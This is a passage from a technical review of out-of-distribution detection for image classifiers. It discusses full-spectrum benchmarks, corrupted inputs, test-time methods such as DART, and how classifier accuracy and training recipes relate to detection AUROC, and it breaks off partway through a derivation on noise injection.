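Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed that a detector should accept pictures of known classes however their appearance has changed, while still rejecting new classes. They built three benchmarks for this:

- In DIGITS, the classifier learns handwritten digits from MNIST. It must accept photographs of house numbers from SVHN, because they show the same ten digits.
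- In OBJECTS, the classifier learns CIFAR-10 and must accept CIFAR-10-C as well as ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes.
- In COVID, the classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source and must accept X-rays from two others.

SVHN is an OOD dataset in the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark but a shifted ID dataset here, because its role depends on which classes the network has learned. On DIGITS, the energy score was as high for near and far OOD images as for the known digits, so the detector accepted everything.

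Their own score, SEM, tries to remove the effect of appearance. It assumes that the features $x$ of an image combine a part $x_s$ that reflects the class and an independent part $x_n$ that reflects style, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. The score is then

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

SEM estimates $p(x)$ from the network's last features, and $p(x_n)$ from the mean and spread of the values in its first layer, which mostly reflect qualities such as contrast and texture. If noise makes a picture of a dog look unusual at both layers, the two effects should cancel. The method depends on class and style being independent, which is only roughly true of real photographs. For example, snow is more common in pictures of huskies than of camels.

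The OBJECTS benchmark also includes CIFAR-100-C, corrupted pictures of new classes, on the OOD side, so a detector can't do well just by accepting or rejecting every image that looks damaged. OpenOOD's version lacks this check because it leaves the OOD sets unchanged. Zhang and colleagues add three kinds of shifted image to the ID side of the ImageNet benchmark: the 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawings and other renditions of known classes from ImageNet-R, and new photographs of the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet-V2.

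Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K then falls by more than 10 points for most detectors. The table lists four of them. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class, and GradNorm measures the size of the gradient the image produces in the network. MOS is a training method that groups the classes and classifies within each group.

| Method | Standard near-OOD AUROC | Full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC | Fall |
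|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 15.23 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 12.57 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 10.26 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 6.68 |

The ranking of the four methods reverses completely between clean images and the full-spectrum test. MSP goes from best to worst, while MOS's score falls the least of all the methods Zhang and colleagues tested.

The averages understate how badly detectors treat the shifted images. AUROC is a share of correctly ordered pairs, so if a fraction $w$ of the ID images are shifted,

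$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{shifted}}$$

where the last term compares only the shifted ID images with the new classes. OpenOOD's test has 45,000 clean ID images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, which together with the ImageNet-C sample makes 50,000 shifted images, so $w$ is about 0.53. Solving for the last term gives about 47% for MSP, slightly worse than guessing, and about 60% for MOS. When MSP compares a shifted picture of a known class with a picture of a similar but new class, it does no better than a coin toss.

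These figures reflect little of the effect of noise, because the roughly 2,000 grainy images make up only about 2% of the ID side, while ImageNet-R makes up almost a third. A network could become much better at handling grain and its full-spectrum score would barely change. Measuring the effect of noise requires a separate score for each corruption, or at least for ImageNet-C alone. The full-spectrum score also depends on how the network was trained, and some kinds of data augmentation narrow the gap.

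### Counting noisy pictures as OOD

Mondal and colleagues do the opposite and treat altered images as the ones to detect. They tuned PLF and 20 other post-hoc detectors on new classes, as is usual, then tested how well each separates clean ImageNet images from corrupted or otherwise altered images of the same classes. A high AUROC here means that the detector scores altered images as less familiar than clean ones. The table compares their ImageNet-C results with the standard near-OOD results on the same ResNet-50.

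| Detector | AUROC, corrupted known classes | AUROC, clean new classes (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.04 | 61.70 |
| KNN | 84.95 | 71.10 |
| PLF | 84.70 | 78.15 |
| ASH | 83.91 | 78.17 |
| Energy | 82.54 | 75.89 |
| MSP | 78.54 | 76.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.12 | 55.44 |

For 19 of the 21 detectors, the first number is higher than the second, which means they separate damaged images from clean ones better than they separate new classes from known ones. Both columns use clean ImageNet images for comparison. The difference is largest for GRAM, at 26 points, so GRAM suits users who want noisy images rejected but not those who want them accepted. The overall pattern is consistent with the drop in scores in the full-spectrum test, where images of new classes often score higher than shifted images of known classes.

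Detectors respond differently to the other altered images. The energy score reaches 87.03% on ImageNet-R, but the best of the 21 detectors reaches only 58.77% on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs look ordinary. These results suggest that the scores react to visible changes in appearance.

Papers use "robust" in different senses, which causes some confusion. Mondal and colleagues describe PLF as more robust when it flags more adversarial images, which are pictures of known classes altered slightly to fool the network. In most work on corruptions, a robust system is one that keeps working when the picture changes. Readers should therefore check which images each paper puts on the OOD side before comparing claims about robustness.

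### Accepting only what the classifier gets right

A compromise is to base the decision on whether the classifier is correct. The detector should accept a noisy picture of a dog if the classifier labels it correctly, but reject it if the classifier labels it a cat. Averly and Chao defended this position in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), arguing that a system should reject inputs that its own model cannot predict correctly, whatever the cause. In practice this combines OOD detection with the failure detection that Jaeger and colleagues favour.

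Zhang and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 is 54.35% accurate on the full-spectrum benchmark, down from 76.18% on clean images. The rule would therefore change the labels of nearly half the known-class images from "accept" to "reject".

As in failure detection, this labelling can make a better classifier look like a worse detector. In the earlier example, suppose the classifier at first misnames only the noisy picture that scores 3. That picture then belongs on the reject side with the pictures that score 4, 2 and 1, and the AUROC is 1.00. If further training teaches the classifier to name the picture correctly without changing any scores, the picture moves to the accept side. It scores lower than the new picture at 4, so the AUROC drops to 0.94 even though the detector behaves as before.

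The rule makes more sense for a system with one fixed classifier, because it measures how many wrong answers reach the user.

### Corrupting known and new classes alike

The tests described so far add noise only to images of known classes. In real use, fog or a dirty lens affects everything the camera sees. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same corruption to both the ID and OOD images. It uses all 15 corruption types at severity 5 and averages a network's scores over them, instead of using a single score on clean images. The ID dataset is ImageNet, the network is a RegNetY-16GF, and the OOD sets are ImageNet-O, Places, SUN, iNaturalist and Textures.

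| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, both corrupted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.94 | 72.81 | 44.64 | 71.57 |
| Energy | 85.52 | 76.15 | 38.25 | 68.91 |
| ODIN | 81.86 | 80.01 | 60.84 | 59.31 |
| GradNorm | 57.26 | 77.44 | 80.50 | 63.80 |
| KNN | 75.87 | 37.77 | 84.79 | 95.58 |
| ViM | 87.60 | 30.28 | 56.58 | 97.30 |
| DART | 96.13 | 89.05 | 15.95 | 19.16 |

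When both known-class and OOD images are corrupted, MSP falsely accepts far more OOD images, GradNorm accepts fewer, and ODIN, which softens the softmax and nudges each input slightly before scoring it, hardly changes. The AUROC of KNN and ViM falls well below 50%, so they usually score corrupted images of new classes as more familiar than corrupted images of known ones. Both methods compare a test image with statistics of the clean training images, and Lee and colleagues suggest that corruption makes those statistics misleading. With CIFAR-100 and a different network, however, KNN still reaches 65.35% under corruption.

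DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, avoids training statistics and learns from the incoming test images. It keeps two average feature vectors, or prototypes, one for familiar images and one for unfamiliar ones, and updates them as follows:

1. For the first batch of images, DART computes MSP and splits the batch into two groups at the threshold that best separates the scores. The average features of the two groups become the first prototypes.
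2. For each later batch, it measures the distance $d_I$ from each image to the familiar prototype and the distance $d_O$ to the unfamiliar one. The score is $1 - d_I/(d_I + d_O)$. An image at distance 2 from the familiar prototype and 6 from the unfamiliar one scores 0.75.
3. It splits the new batch by this score, discards outliers, averages each group again and blends the result with the old prototypes, so that they follow gradual changes such as worsening weather.
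4. At regular intervals, it checks whether the two prototypes have swapped places, using MSP as a reference, and swaps them back if necessary.

DART does this in several layers of the network and averages the scores, because corruptions affect layers differently. In one test on CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise reduced the difference between known and new classes mainly in the late layers, and defocus blur did so in the early ones.

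On corrupted ImageNet data, DART beat ODIN, the next-best method, by 9.04 points of AUROC and accepted 40 percentage points fewer OOD images. The gain varied a lot by dataset. DART's AUROC was 99.43% on corrupted Textures images but 66.63% on corrupted ImageNet-O, less than a point above the next-best method. On CIFAR-100-C, OODD, which also adapts during testing, had a higher AUROC than DART (83.56% against 77.69%), but DART accepted slightly fewer OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

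The comparison also favours DART in some ways. Most of the other detectors score each image separately, whereas DART can use whole batches, and half of every batch in the main tests is OOD. DART always splits a batch into two groups, so it relies on having both in-distribution and OOD images. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that very uneven batches can distort the prototypes, but report that with more careful initialization the method still works when only 1% of images are OOD. When they mixed all five OOD datasets in one stream, DART's AUROC fell to 68.08%. They consider such a mixture unlikely in practice, since a self-driving car may encounter an unknown vehicle but is very unlikely to encounter a medical scan.

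Their FPR95 figures also use a threshold set on corrupted images. A deployed system with a threshold chosen on clean images would probably do worse, since noise shifts the scores.

Krumpl and colleagues found another case in which noise helps. They added Gaussian noise to test images in ICONIC-444's almond task and tested 22 detectors at each of five severities. Detection mostly got worse as the noise increased, but KNN improved on the far, extreme and synthetic OOD images at severities 4 and 5. They suggest that noise may add cues that separate known from OOD images, much as ODIN's small changes to the input do. They do not specify whether they added noise to the known images, the OOD images or both. If both were noisy, KNN did separate noisy almonds from noisy stones more easily, but if only the OOD images were, it may just have detected the noise.

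### Real cameras

The corruptions so far all come from software that changes a finished digital image. A real camera in a dark room loses information before that image exists, and the camera's settings affect how much. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of about 202,000 pictures taken with a real camera under different lighting and camera settings. The setup was controlled, so the labels are known and the damage comes from the sensor and the light.

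Baek and colleagues found that existing OOD detectors did not handle these pictures well, and concluded that researchers should reconsider how they define OOD. They also found that adjusting the camera could improve a classifier's accuracy considerably without a larger network. A system that detects a dark image can therefore sometimes take a better one, instead of only accepting or rejecting the first.

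### CLIP and similar models

CLIP is a network trained on pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, so it can be used without training on those classes. The usual detector for CLIP, MCM, turns the similarities into softmax probabilities and uses the largest as its score, as MSP does.

CLIP gets much higher detection scores than ordinary classifiers on clean images, but corruption lowers its scores by about as much. When Lee and colleagues corrupted both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, MCM fell 15 points, from 96.39% to 81.43%, while MSP on the RegNet fell 14. LoCoOp, which adjusts the wording of the descriptions using a few training images, fell from 97.14% to 84.18%. DART, which also uses CLIP's features, fell less, from 99.65% to 96.30%.

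Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary classifier of the same size on the full-spectrum benchmark. CLIP was clearly better on far-OOD images, with or without the shifted ID images, but the near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, did better than the ordinary classifier in every comparison after they added a simple classification layer. Both networks were trained on far more varied images than an ImageNet classifier, which probably helps, although the comparison does not isolate that cause.

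The advantage disappears when the known images are unusual. On ICONIC-444's almond task, CLIP classified only 20.34% of the almond products correctly, and 34.70% after Krumpl and colleagues improved the class descriptions. MCM's AUROC on the synthetic-OOD images was 9.60%, so in about nine pairs out of ten, it scored the artificial or damaged image as more familiar than the clean almond. Krumpl and colleagues note that such close-up industrial photographs are rare on the web, so the almonds are unfamiliar to CLIP even though the test counts them as known. GalLop, a method that trains on 16 almond images, raised accuracy to 78.45% and the synthetic AUROC to 87.25%. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the full set reached 95.53% accuracy.

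### Should a detector reject a noisy picture?

Zhang and colleagues give two arguments for accepting noisy pictures of known classes. First, people accept them. Someone sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not put a blurry dog in a pile for unknown objects. Second, systems usually withhold or distrust a prediction when the detector flags the input, so a detector that rejects noisy pictures throws away correct answers and cancels the benefit of making the classifier robust. Yang and colleagues, who proposed the full-spectrum test, add that generalising beyond the training data is the main goal of machine learning. Their COVID benchmark illustrates this, since a tool that rejects every X-ray from a different hospital's machine is of little use outside the hospital that trained it.

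Mondal and colleagues argue that corruption can make a network's output unreliable, and that a detector should warn the user when this happens. The fall in accuracy from 76.18% to 54.35% on the full-spectrum images supports their argument. It also weakens the comparison with people, because a person can still recognize a dog in a blurry image and the network often cannot. When a doctor is available to look at a medical scan, rejecting it needlessly wastes a few minutes, but a wrong diagnosis may do far more harm.

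Rejecting all noisy images is a crude way to avoid errors, because at 54.35% accuracy it would also discard the network's correct answers on more than half of them. Detectors don't reliably flag images on which a network's accuracy drops. Recht and colleagues, who collected ImageNet-V2 in 2019, found that classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, yet the detectors that Mondal and colleagues tested could barely distinguish its images from the original ones. If the aim is to avoid errors, it would be better to measure errors directly, as failure detection does.

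Rejection also becomes less informative when noise affects every image. In fog, a detector that rejects foggy images rejects all of them, so its rejections no longer distinguish a familiar car from an unfamiliar object on the road. A self-driving car may well need to slow down in fog, but it would need a separate signal to detect an unfamiliar object ahead.

The two sides differ mainly on what a detector's flag should mean. If it means that the image shows something new, the detector should accept a noisy image of a known class, such as a dog. If it means that the classifier's answer is unreliable, the decision to flag a noisy image should depend on how well the classifier handles noise, and may change whenever someone retrains the classifier.

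ImageNet-C does not mark which images a corruption has made unrecognisable, so a full-spectrum test requires the detector to accept images of known classes at severity 5 just as at severity 1.

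## Does a more accurate classifier detect unfamiliar inputs better?

A more accurate classifier detects unfamiliar inputs better only up to a point. Strong classifiers usually detect new classes better than weak ones, but this pattern, which many took for a general rule for several years, does not hold among strong classifiers. Some training recipes add four or five points of accuracy but lower AUROC by more than ten points. These studies measure accuracy on clean test images, so they bear only indirectly on accuracy under noise.

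### What each score compares

A classifier names a dog correctly if the dog logit is larger than the cat and horse logits, by however little, so accuracy depends on comparisons within a single picture. AUROC instead compares the detector's scores for different pictures, and the dog has to score higher than an unfamiliar animal such as a tapir.

Training can therefore change how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs without changing its accuracy. Suppose further training lowers the dog's logits from 9, 4 and 1 to 5, 0 and −3. The softmax probabilities, prediction and training loss stay the same, but a tapir whose largest logit is 6 now counts as more familiar than the dog under the maximum logit score. Such a shift doesn't affect MSP, but a change of scale does. Halving the dog's original logits leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers MSP from 0.993 to 0.909, below that of a tapir that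 the network classifies as a horse with 95% confidence.

Training a classifier also doesn't reward it for learning what sets a new class apart, which is why the small network that Li and colleagues trained represented dogs much like cats. To test how much information ordinary networks keep, they took four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known pictures from those of OOD pictures. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would not have the OOD pictures in advance. Even with this advantage, the linear classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from the known pictures, so for some pictures the features no longer contained the difference between known and OOD.

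Much of the remaining information is hard to use. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated a given OOD set, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points of AUROC on average. But for one of the networks, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The labels of the known classes don't indicate which directions a detector should use.

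### How accuracy enters the AUROC

Accuracy does affect AUROC in one way. The full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average of the scores for clean and shifted ID pictures, and the same reasoning applies to correctly and incorrectly classified ones. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The first term on the right compares the correctly classified ID pictures with the OOD pictures, and the second compares the misclassified ID pictures with the OOD pictures. The identity holds exactly for any detector, as long as $a$ and the AUROC are computed on the same ID pictures.

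If misclassified pictures get low scores, the weaker term has less weight when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports both terms for three detectors, averaged over its 56 networks. The table combines them with the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (76.2%) and of the most accurate network in the study (80.9%).

| Detector | AUROC, correct ID | AUROC, incorrect ID | Total at 76.2% accuracy | Total at 80.9% accuracy |
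|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 85.24 | 86.32 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 87.90 | 88.14 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 89.67 | 89.67 |

With MSP, a 4.7-point gain in accuracy raises AUROC by about 1.1 points, and a 1.3-point fall in the first term would cancel that. With KNN, the same gain in accuracy raises AUROC by about 0.2 points. With GRAM, it doesn't raise AUROC, because GRAM scores correctly and incorrectly classified images alike.

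Even these small gains depend on the two terms staying constant, and they may not. Suppose four known pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the classifier gets only the last one wrong, and two new pictures score 0.7 and 0.3. Accuracy is 75%, the two terms are 5/6 for the correctly classified pictures and 1/2 for the misclassified one, and the AUROC is 0.75. If more training corrects the fourth label without changing any score, accuracy rises to 100%, but the AUROC stays at 0.75 because it can improve only if the scores change. The newly correct picture joins the first group and lowers its average from 5/6 to 3/4.

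The identity also holds for noisy ID pictures, with noisy accuracy in place of $a$, and noisy accuracy has more room to improve. If training raised it from 40% to 60%, and MSP's 23-point gap between correctly and incorrectly classified pictures were the same under noise, the AUROC of noisy ID pictures against new classes would rise by 4.6 points. This figure is only an illustration, because the 56-network study did not measure the gap under noise.

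### How researchers came to link the two

The belief that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs comes mostly from *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021). Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field with nearly the same task: a classifier must name known classes and spot new ones. Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that are better at naming known classes also tend to be better at spotting new ones, although one might expect a strong classifier to fit its training classes so closely that it handles new ones badly.

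In one study, researchers trained a small network with three methods on standard small datasets, held some classes back, and compared accuracy on the known classes with AUROC for detecting the held-back ones. The correlation was 0.95. On ImageNet, with networks of several designs, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

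They then used this link to improve detection. Longer training, stronger augmentation, label smoothing and other changes raised MSP's AUROC on a Tiny ImageNet test from 57.7% to 82.7%. With the maximum logit as its score, the improved plain classifier beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks. Many of those methods had been published with their own carefully tuned training, often without accuracy figures, so part of their apparent advantage may have come from better classification.

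Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Training with the usual classification loss on unlimited data would produce a calibrated classifier, so a classifier with lower test error should be better calibrated. Its low confidence should then be a better sign that something is wrong. This argument covers only known classes, and a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on dogs, cats and horses can still be certain that a tapir is a horse.

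Later data give the calibration account little support. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares each network's calibration error with its detection scores and finds a Spearman rank correlation of −0.17. Larger errors go with worse detection, as expected, but this relation comes almost entirely from adversarially trained networks and is close to zero in the other training families.

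Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested the link on a much larger scale, with 525 public ImageNet classifiers and MSP as the main score. They built a separate set of tests for each classifier:

1. They took classes from ImageNet-21K that are not in ImageNet-1K and removed near-duplicates and overlapping objects.
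2. They measured how confident the classifier was, on average, about pictures of each new class.
3. They sorted the classes by that confidence and picked eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest to the hardest for that classifier.
4. They measured AUROC on each group, using pictures that had played no part in the sorting.

Tailoring the tests avoids a flaw in the older ImageNet-O set, whose makers chose images that fooled one ResNet-50, which made that network look unusually bad. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with average AUROC, the strongest of any factor the study examined.

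Among the 20% most accurate classifiers, however, the correlation between accuracy and detection fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the difficulty level. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, because any correlation with accuracy shrinks when the networks all have similar accuracy. But in the same group, detection was more strongly correlated with how well a classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. That correlation was 0.4 to 0.5 across all the networks and 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate.

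Both studies compared networks that differed in design and size as well as accuracy, and greater size may improve both accuracy and detection. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also complicates the comparison because it tends to raise accuracy and can expose a network to the "new" classes in advance. Vaze and colleagues point out that this pretraining helped their vision transformer, which did not follow the trend.

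By 2024 two of the same researchers, Vaze and Han, had reported more mixed results with Hongjun Wang. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* finds that as accuracy rises, detection improves on small datasets but worsens on large ones. The large-scale comparison covers only a few training methods, one of which uses extra outlier images, so it cannot show whether the pattern holds in general.

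### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, deliberately lowered accuracy by training classifiers on wrong labels (label noise, not input noise). They used 22 sets of labels, some clean, some with real human errors and some with artificial errors at the same rates, from 9% to 40%. Combining these with three network designs, three random seeds and two stopping points gave 396 classifiers. They tested 20 detectors with each classifier on seven OOD datasets.

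Even when only 9% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than five points. Accuracy and AUROC fell together, most predictably for MSP and less so for detectors that use earlier layers of the network.

To find out why, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues computed the two terms of the identity separately. MSP's median AUROC for misclassified ID images against OOD images was about 50%, which is chance, however accurate the classifier was. This term has little weight when the classifier makes few mistakes, but it lowers the overall AUROC more as mistakes increase. The correlation between accuracy and detection therefore partly reflects the detector's tendency to treat the classifier's errors as unfamiliar inputs. Improving the classifier makes this tendency less visible in the overall AUROC but doesn't remove it. The same tendency would be useful in failure detection, where the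 goal is to flag errors.

Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 60% or more on misclassified pictures: GRAM, ViM, the Mahalanobis score and a multi-layer version of it. None of the others exceeded 55%. On a dataset of clothing photographs, MSP's best result fell from 77.57% with clean labels to 66.02% when 38% of the labels were wrong, while KNN's barely changed, from 85.32% to 85.50%.

At a fixed rate of label errors, the kind of error made little difference to accuracy in the experiments but a clear difference to AUROC. Errors spread evenly over all pictures lowered AUROC the most, and real human errors lowered it less than artificial ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that human errors concentrate in certain classes and kinds of picture, so the network can learn where to be unsure and stay confident elsewhere. Evenly spread errors teach it to be slightly unsure about everything,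 so its confidence differs less between known and new classes.

### One network design, 56 training recipes

Label errors make classifiers worse, and the more practical question is what happens when better training makes them more accurate. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, by the group that built ICONIC-444, removes two of the complications above by keeping the network (ResNet-50) and the training data (ImageNet-1K) the same. The researchers took 56 public networks that differed only in how their makers had trained them:

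- one with the original 2015-style recipe;
- 15 from an adversarial training series, which trains on pictures altered slightly to fool the network;
- 22 with various forms of data augmentation;
- 7 that learned most of their features by comparing pictures with one another before learning to classify;
- 10 with modern "improved" recipes, which combine many changes to raise accuracy;
- one whose spatial filters stayed at random values.

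They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network. The eight OOD sets were the five from OpenOOD's ImageNet test, two "extreme" OOD sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and a set of synthetic images that imitates faults such as sensor failures. They retuned each detector for each network so that it would not carry over settings that suited the original recipe.

The table shows nine of the 56 networks. AUROC is the average over all detectors and OOD sets.

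| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest alterations | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Adversarial, medium | 62.86 | 79.85 |
| Adversarial, mild | 73.22 | 87.50 |
| Original recipe | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| AugMix (augmentation) | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| A2 (improved recipe) | 79.86 | 86.74 |
| A1 (improved recipe) | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| A1h (improved recipe) | 80.15 | 75.69 |
| TorchVision 2 (improved recipe) | 80.92 | 74.33 |

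Detection improves with accuracy until accuracy reaches about the level of the original training recipe, then declines. The most accurate network, trained with a recipe from the TorchVision library, detects new classes about as badly as an adversarially trained network with 56% accuracy. The same rise and fall appears in all four OOD groups. In the supplement, FPR95, for which lower is better, correspondingly falls and then rises.

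Some pairs of networks show more clearly than the curve that accuracy and AUROC can diverge. A1 and A1h differ by 0.01 points in accuracy and by 9 points in AUROC. A network trained only on stylised images has an accuracy of 60.22% and an AUROC of 84.65%. One trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, is about 18 points more accurate, at 78.62%, but its AUROC is five points lower, at 79.65%.

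The researchers also checked whether detectors merely pick out the classifier's mistakes, as the label-noise experiments suggested. The two terms of the identity had a correlation of 0.87, and the term for misclassified pictures was about 10 points lower on average. On the original ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated misclassified pictures from OOD pictures significantly better than chance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got worse results, possibly because their classifiers learned from smaller datasets and often from wrong labels.

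The parallel fall helps explain the decline. If accuracy affected AUROC only through the share of mistakes, the most accurate recipes would have a slightly higher AUROC. Their AUROC falls because their scores for known classes overlap more with their scores for new classes, even on the pictures they classify correctly.

### The detector matters as much as the recipe

The researchers used a standard analysis of variance to find out what drives differences in AUROC across all combinations of recipe, detector and OOD group.

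| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD group (near, far, extreme or synthetic) | 34.2% |
| Pairing of recipe and detector | 21.1% |
| Recipe alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Pairing of detector and OOD group | 5.3% |
| Pairing of recipe and OOD group | 3.4% |
| All three in combination | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The effect of pairing a recipe with a detector is how much better or worse the detector does on a particular network than the averages for the recipe and the detector would predict. Its share is 21.1%, more than the recipe's and the detector's separate shares combined. Without the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every detector does poorly, it rises to about a third.

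A network has one accuracy, so a single curve from accuracy to AUROC, whatever its shape, could explain at most the 9.7% share that belongs to the recipe alone. Accuracy could explain more only if each detector had its own curve, and the curves do differ. MSP improves steeply with accuracy up to the original recipe, as expected from its large gap between correctly and incorrectly classified pictures, while KNN improves only modestly. Beyond the original recipe, ReAct and SCALE, a detector that rescales the features before computing an energy score, decline sharply. GRAM hardly declines, and one detector that compares softmax outputs with class averages does not decline at all.

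SCALE still has the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, with GRAM second at 6.54. But SCALE, ReAct and ASH perform at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, and their results vary widely on the others. The researchers conclude that these detectors are tailored to the network they were developed on. ReAct, for example, relies on a pattern of unusually high activations that newer training recipes alter.

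GRAM loses only 1.74 points on average when it is used on the other networks instead of the original. fDBD, which measures how far a picture lies from the boundaries between classes, loses 2.17. For networks with heavily modified training, the researchers recommend either detectors like these, which use distances or feature statistics, or a test made specifically for the network.

### How far the result reaches

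The evidence for the decline looks weak at first sight. Up to the original recipe, accuracy and AUROC have a Spearman correlation of 0.38. Beyond it, the correlation is −0.082, which would account for less than 1% of the variation in rank. This second correlation is statistically significant, but the test is less informative than usual because the thousands of data points repeatedly use the same few dozen networks.

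The size of this correlation is misleading, though, because it pools all the detectors and OOD sets, and the differences among those outweigh everything else. The supplement lists each network's average AUROC. Among the 27 networks at least as accurate as the original, counting the original itself, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is about −0.58. The decline in AUROC is therefore substantial when one compares networks instead of individual tests.

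Whether accuracy is the cause is less clear. The supplement reports no significant correlation between accuracy and detection within the augmentation family, the improved recipes or the networks that learned by comparing pictures. The decline comes mostly from a difference between families. The ten improved recipes average 79.7% accuracy and 81.7% AUROC, while the 22 augmentation recipes average 75.6% and 87.4%. The improved recipes share several ingredients, so something other than accuracy could well be responsible. The rise is also hard to attribute to accuracy, since it comes mainly from adversarial training, which lowers accuracy but also changes the network in other ways.

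Like OpenOOD's ImageNet test, the study uses one public copy of each network, so small gaps mean little. AugMix has the highest AUROC of the 56 networks, but it leads the original recipe by only 0.65 points. The 9-point gap between A1 and A1h is much stronger evidence, although it could also change with another run.

The average over 21 detectors probably overstates the decline an engineer would see after choosing the best detector for each network. The average falls partly because several detectors work well on the original network but fail on others. The stability of GRAM and fDBD suggests that the newer networks keep much of the information needed to recognise new classes, even when MSP or ReAct can no longer use it.

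Using only ResNet-50 keeps the comparison controlled but limits how widely its results apply. In a small check with four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K, the researchers found higher accuracy but no better detection. Galil and colleagues, by contrast, found that some vision transformers beat every other kind of network at detection. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K may explain part of the disagreement, since it helped detection in their tests. The choice of detector may explain some of the rest, because they relied mainly on MSP, while many of the 21 detectors in the ResNet-50 comparison come from work on ResNets.

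Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, provide supporting evidence from other networks. They trained one convolutional and one transformer architecture on four datasets of small images, using three training methods. They then measured neural collapse in each network's features in eight ways. Neural collapse is the tendency of a well-trained classifier to pack each class's features tightly around their average and to spread the class averages evenly.

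Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the training method. The association remained after Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier allowed for each network's performance on known classes, and they say this agrees with the rise and fall in the 56 ResNets. Two equally accurate networks can arrange their features differently, and the arrangement affects which detector works.

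They also used the measurements to choose detectors. They fitted a simple statistical model on VGG-13 convolutional networks to learn which detectors did well with which measurements. The model then shortlisted detectors for networks of a different design, ResNet-18, without using any OOD pictures for them. The average gap in performance from the best possible choice was 55% to 80% smaller with the shortlist than with always using the strongest single detector. This assumes that the user picks the best detector on the shortlist, which in practice would take some further testing.

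Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank detectors with measures from failure detection, so their results do not transfer directly to AUROC. They also cite an experiment in which Harun and colleagues controlled how strongly a network's features collapsed during training. Stronger collapse improved the detection of new classes but worsened generalisation to shifted data.

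## Why can a regulariser that protects against noise lower detection scores?

Noise injection trains a network to give the same label to many noisy copies of each training picture, so the network learns to respond less to changes in its input. If it also responds less to the features that distinguish a tapir from a horse, it will label a grainy picture of a dog correctly but accept the tapir as familiar. Whether this happens depends on which changes the network learns to ignore, and a short derivation shows how noise injection affects this.

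### What noise adds to the training loss

Let $L(x)$ be the training loss for a picture $x$ with a fixed label, and let $\delta$ be the noise, with one random number $\delta_i$ for each pixel value $x_i$. For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \delta_i \delta_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}$$

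The first derivatives measure how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, and the second derivatives measure how fast those rates change. Training uses many random draws of the noise, so the average over $\delta$ is what matters.

Gaussian noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and it is independent from one pixel value to the next. The first-derivative terms average to zero, and so do the products of different pixel values. Only the squares remain:

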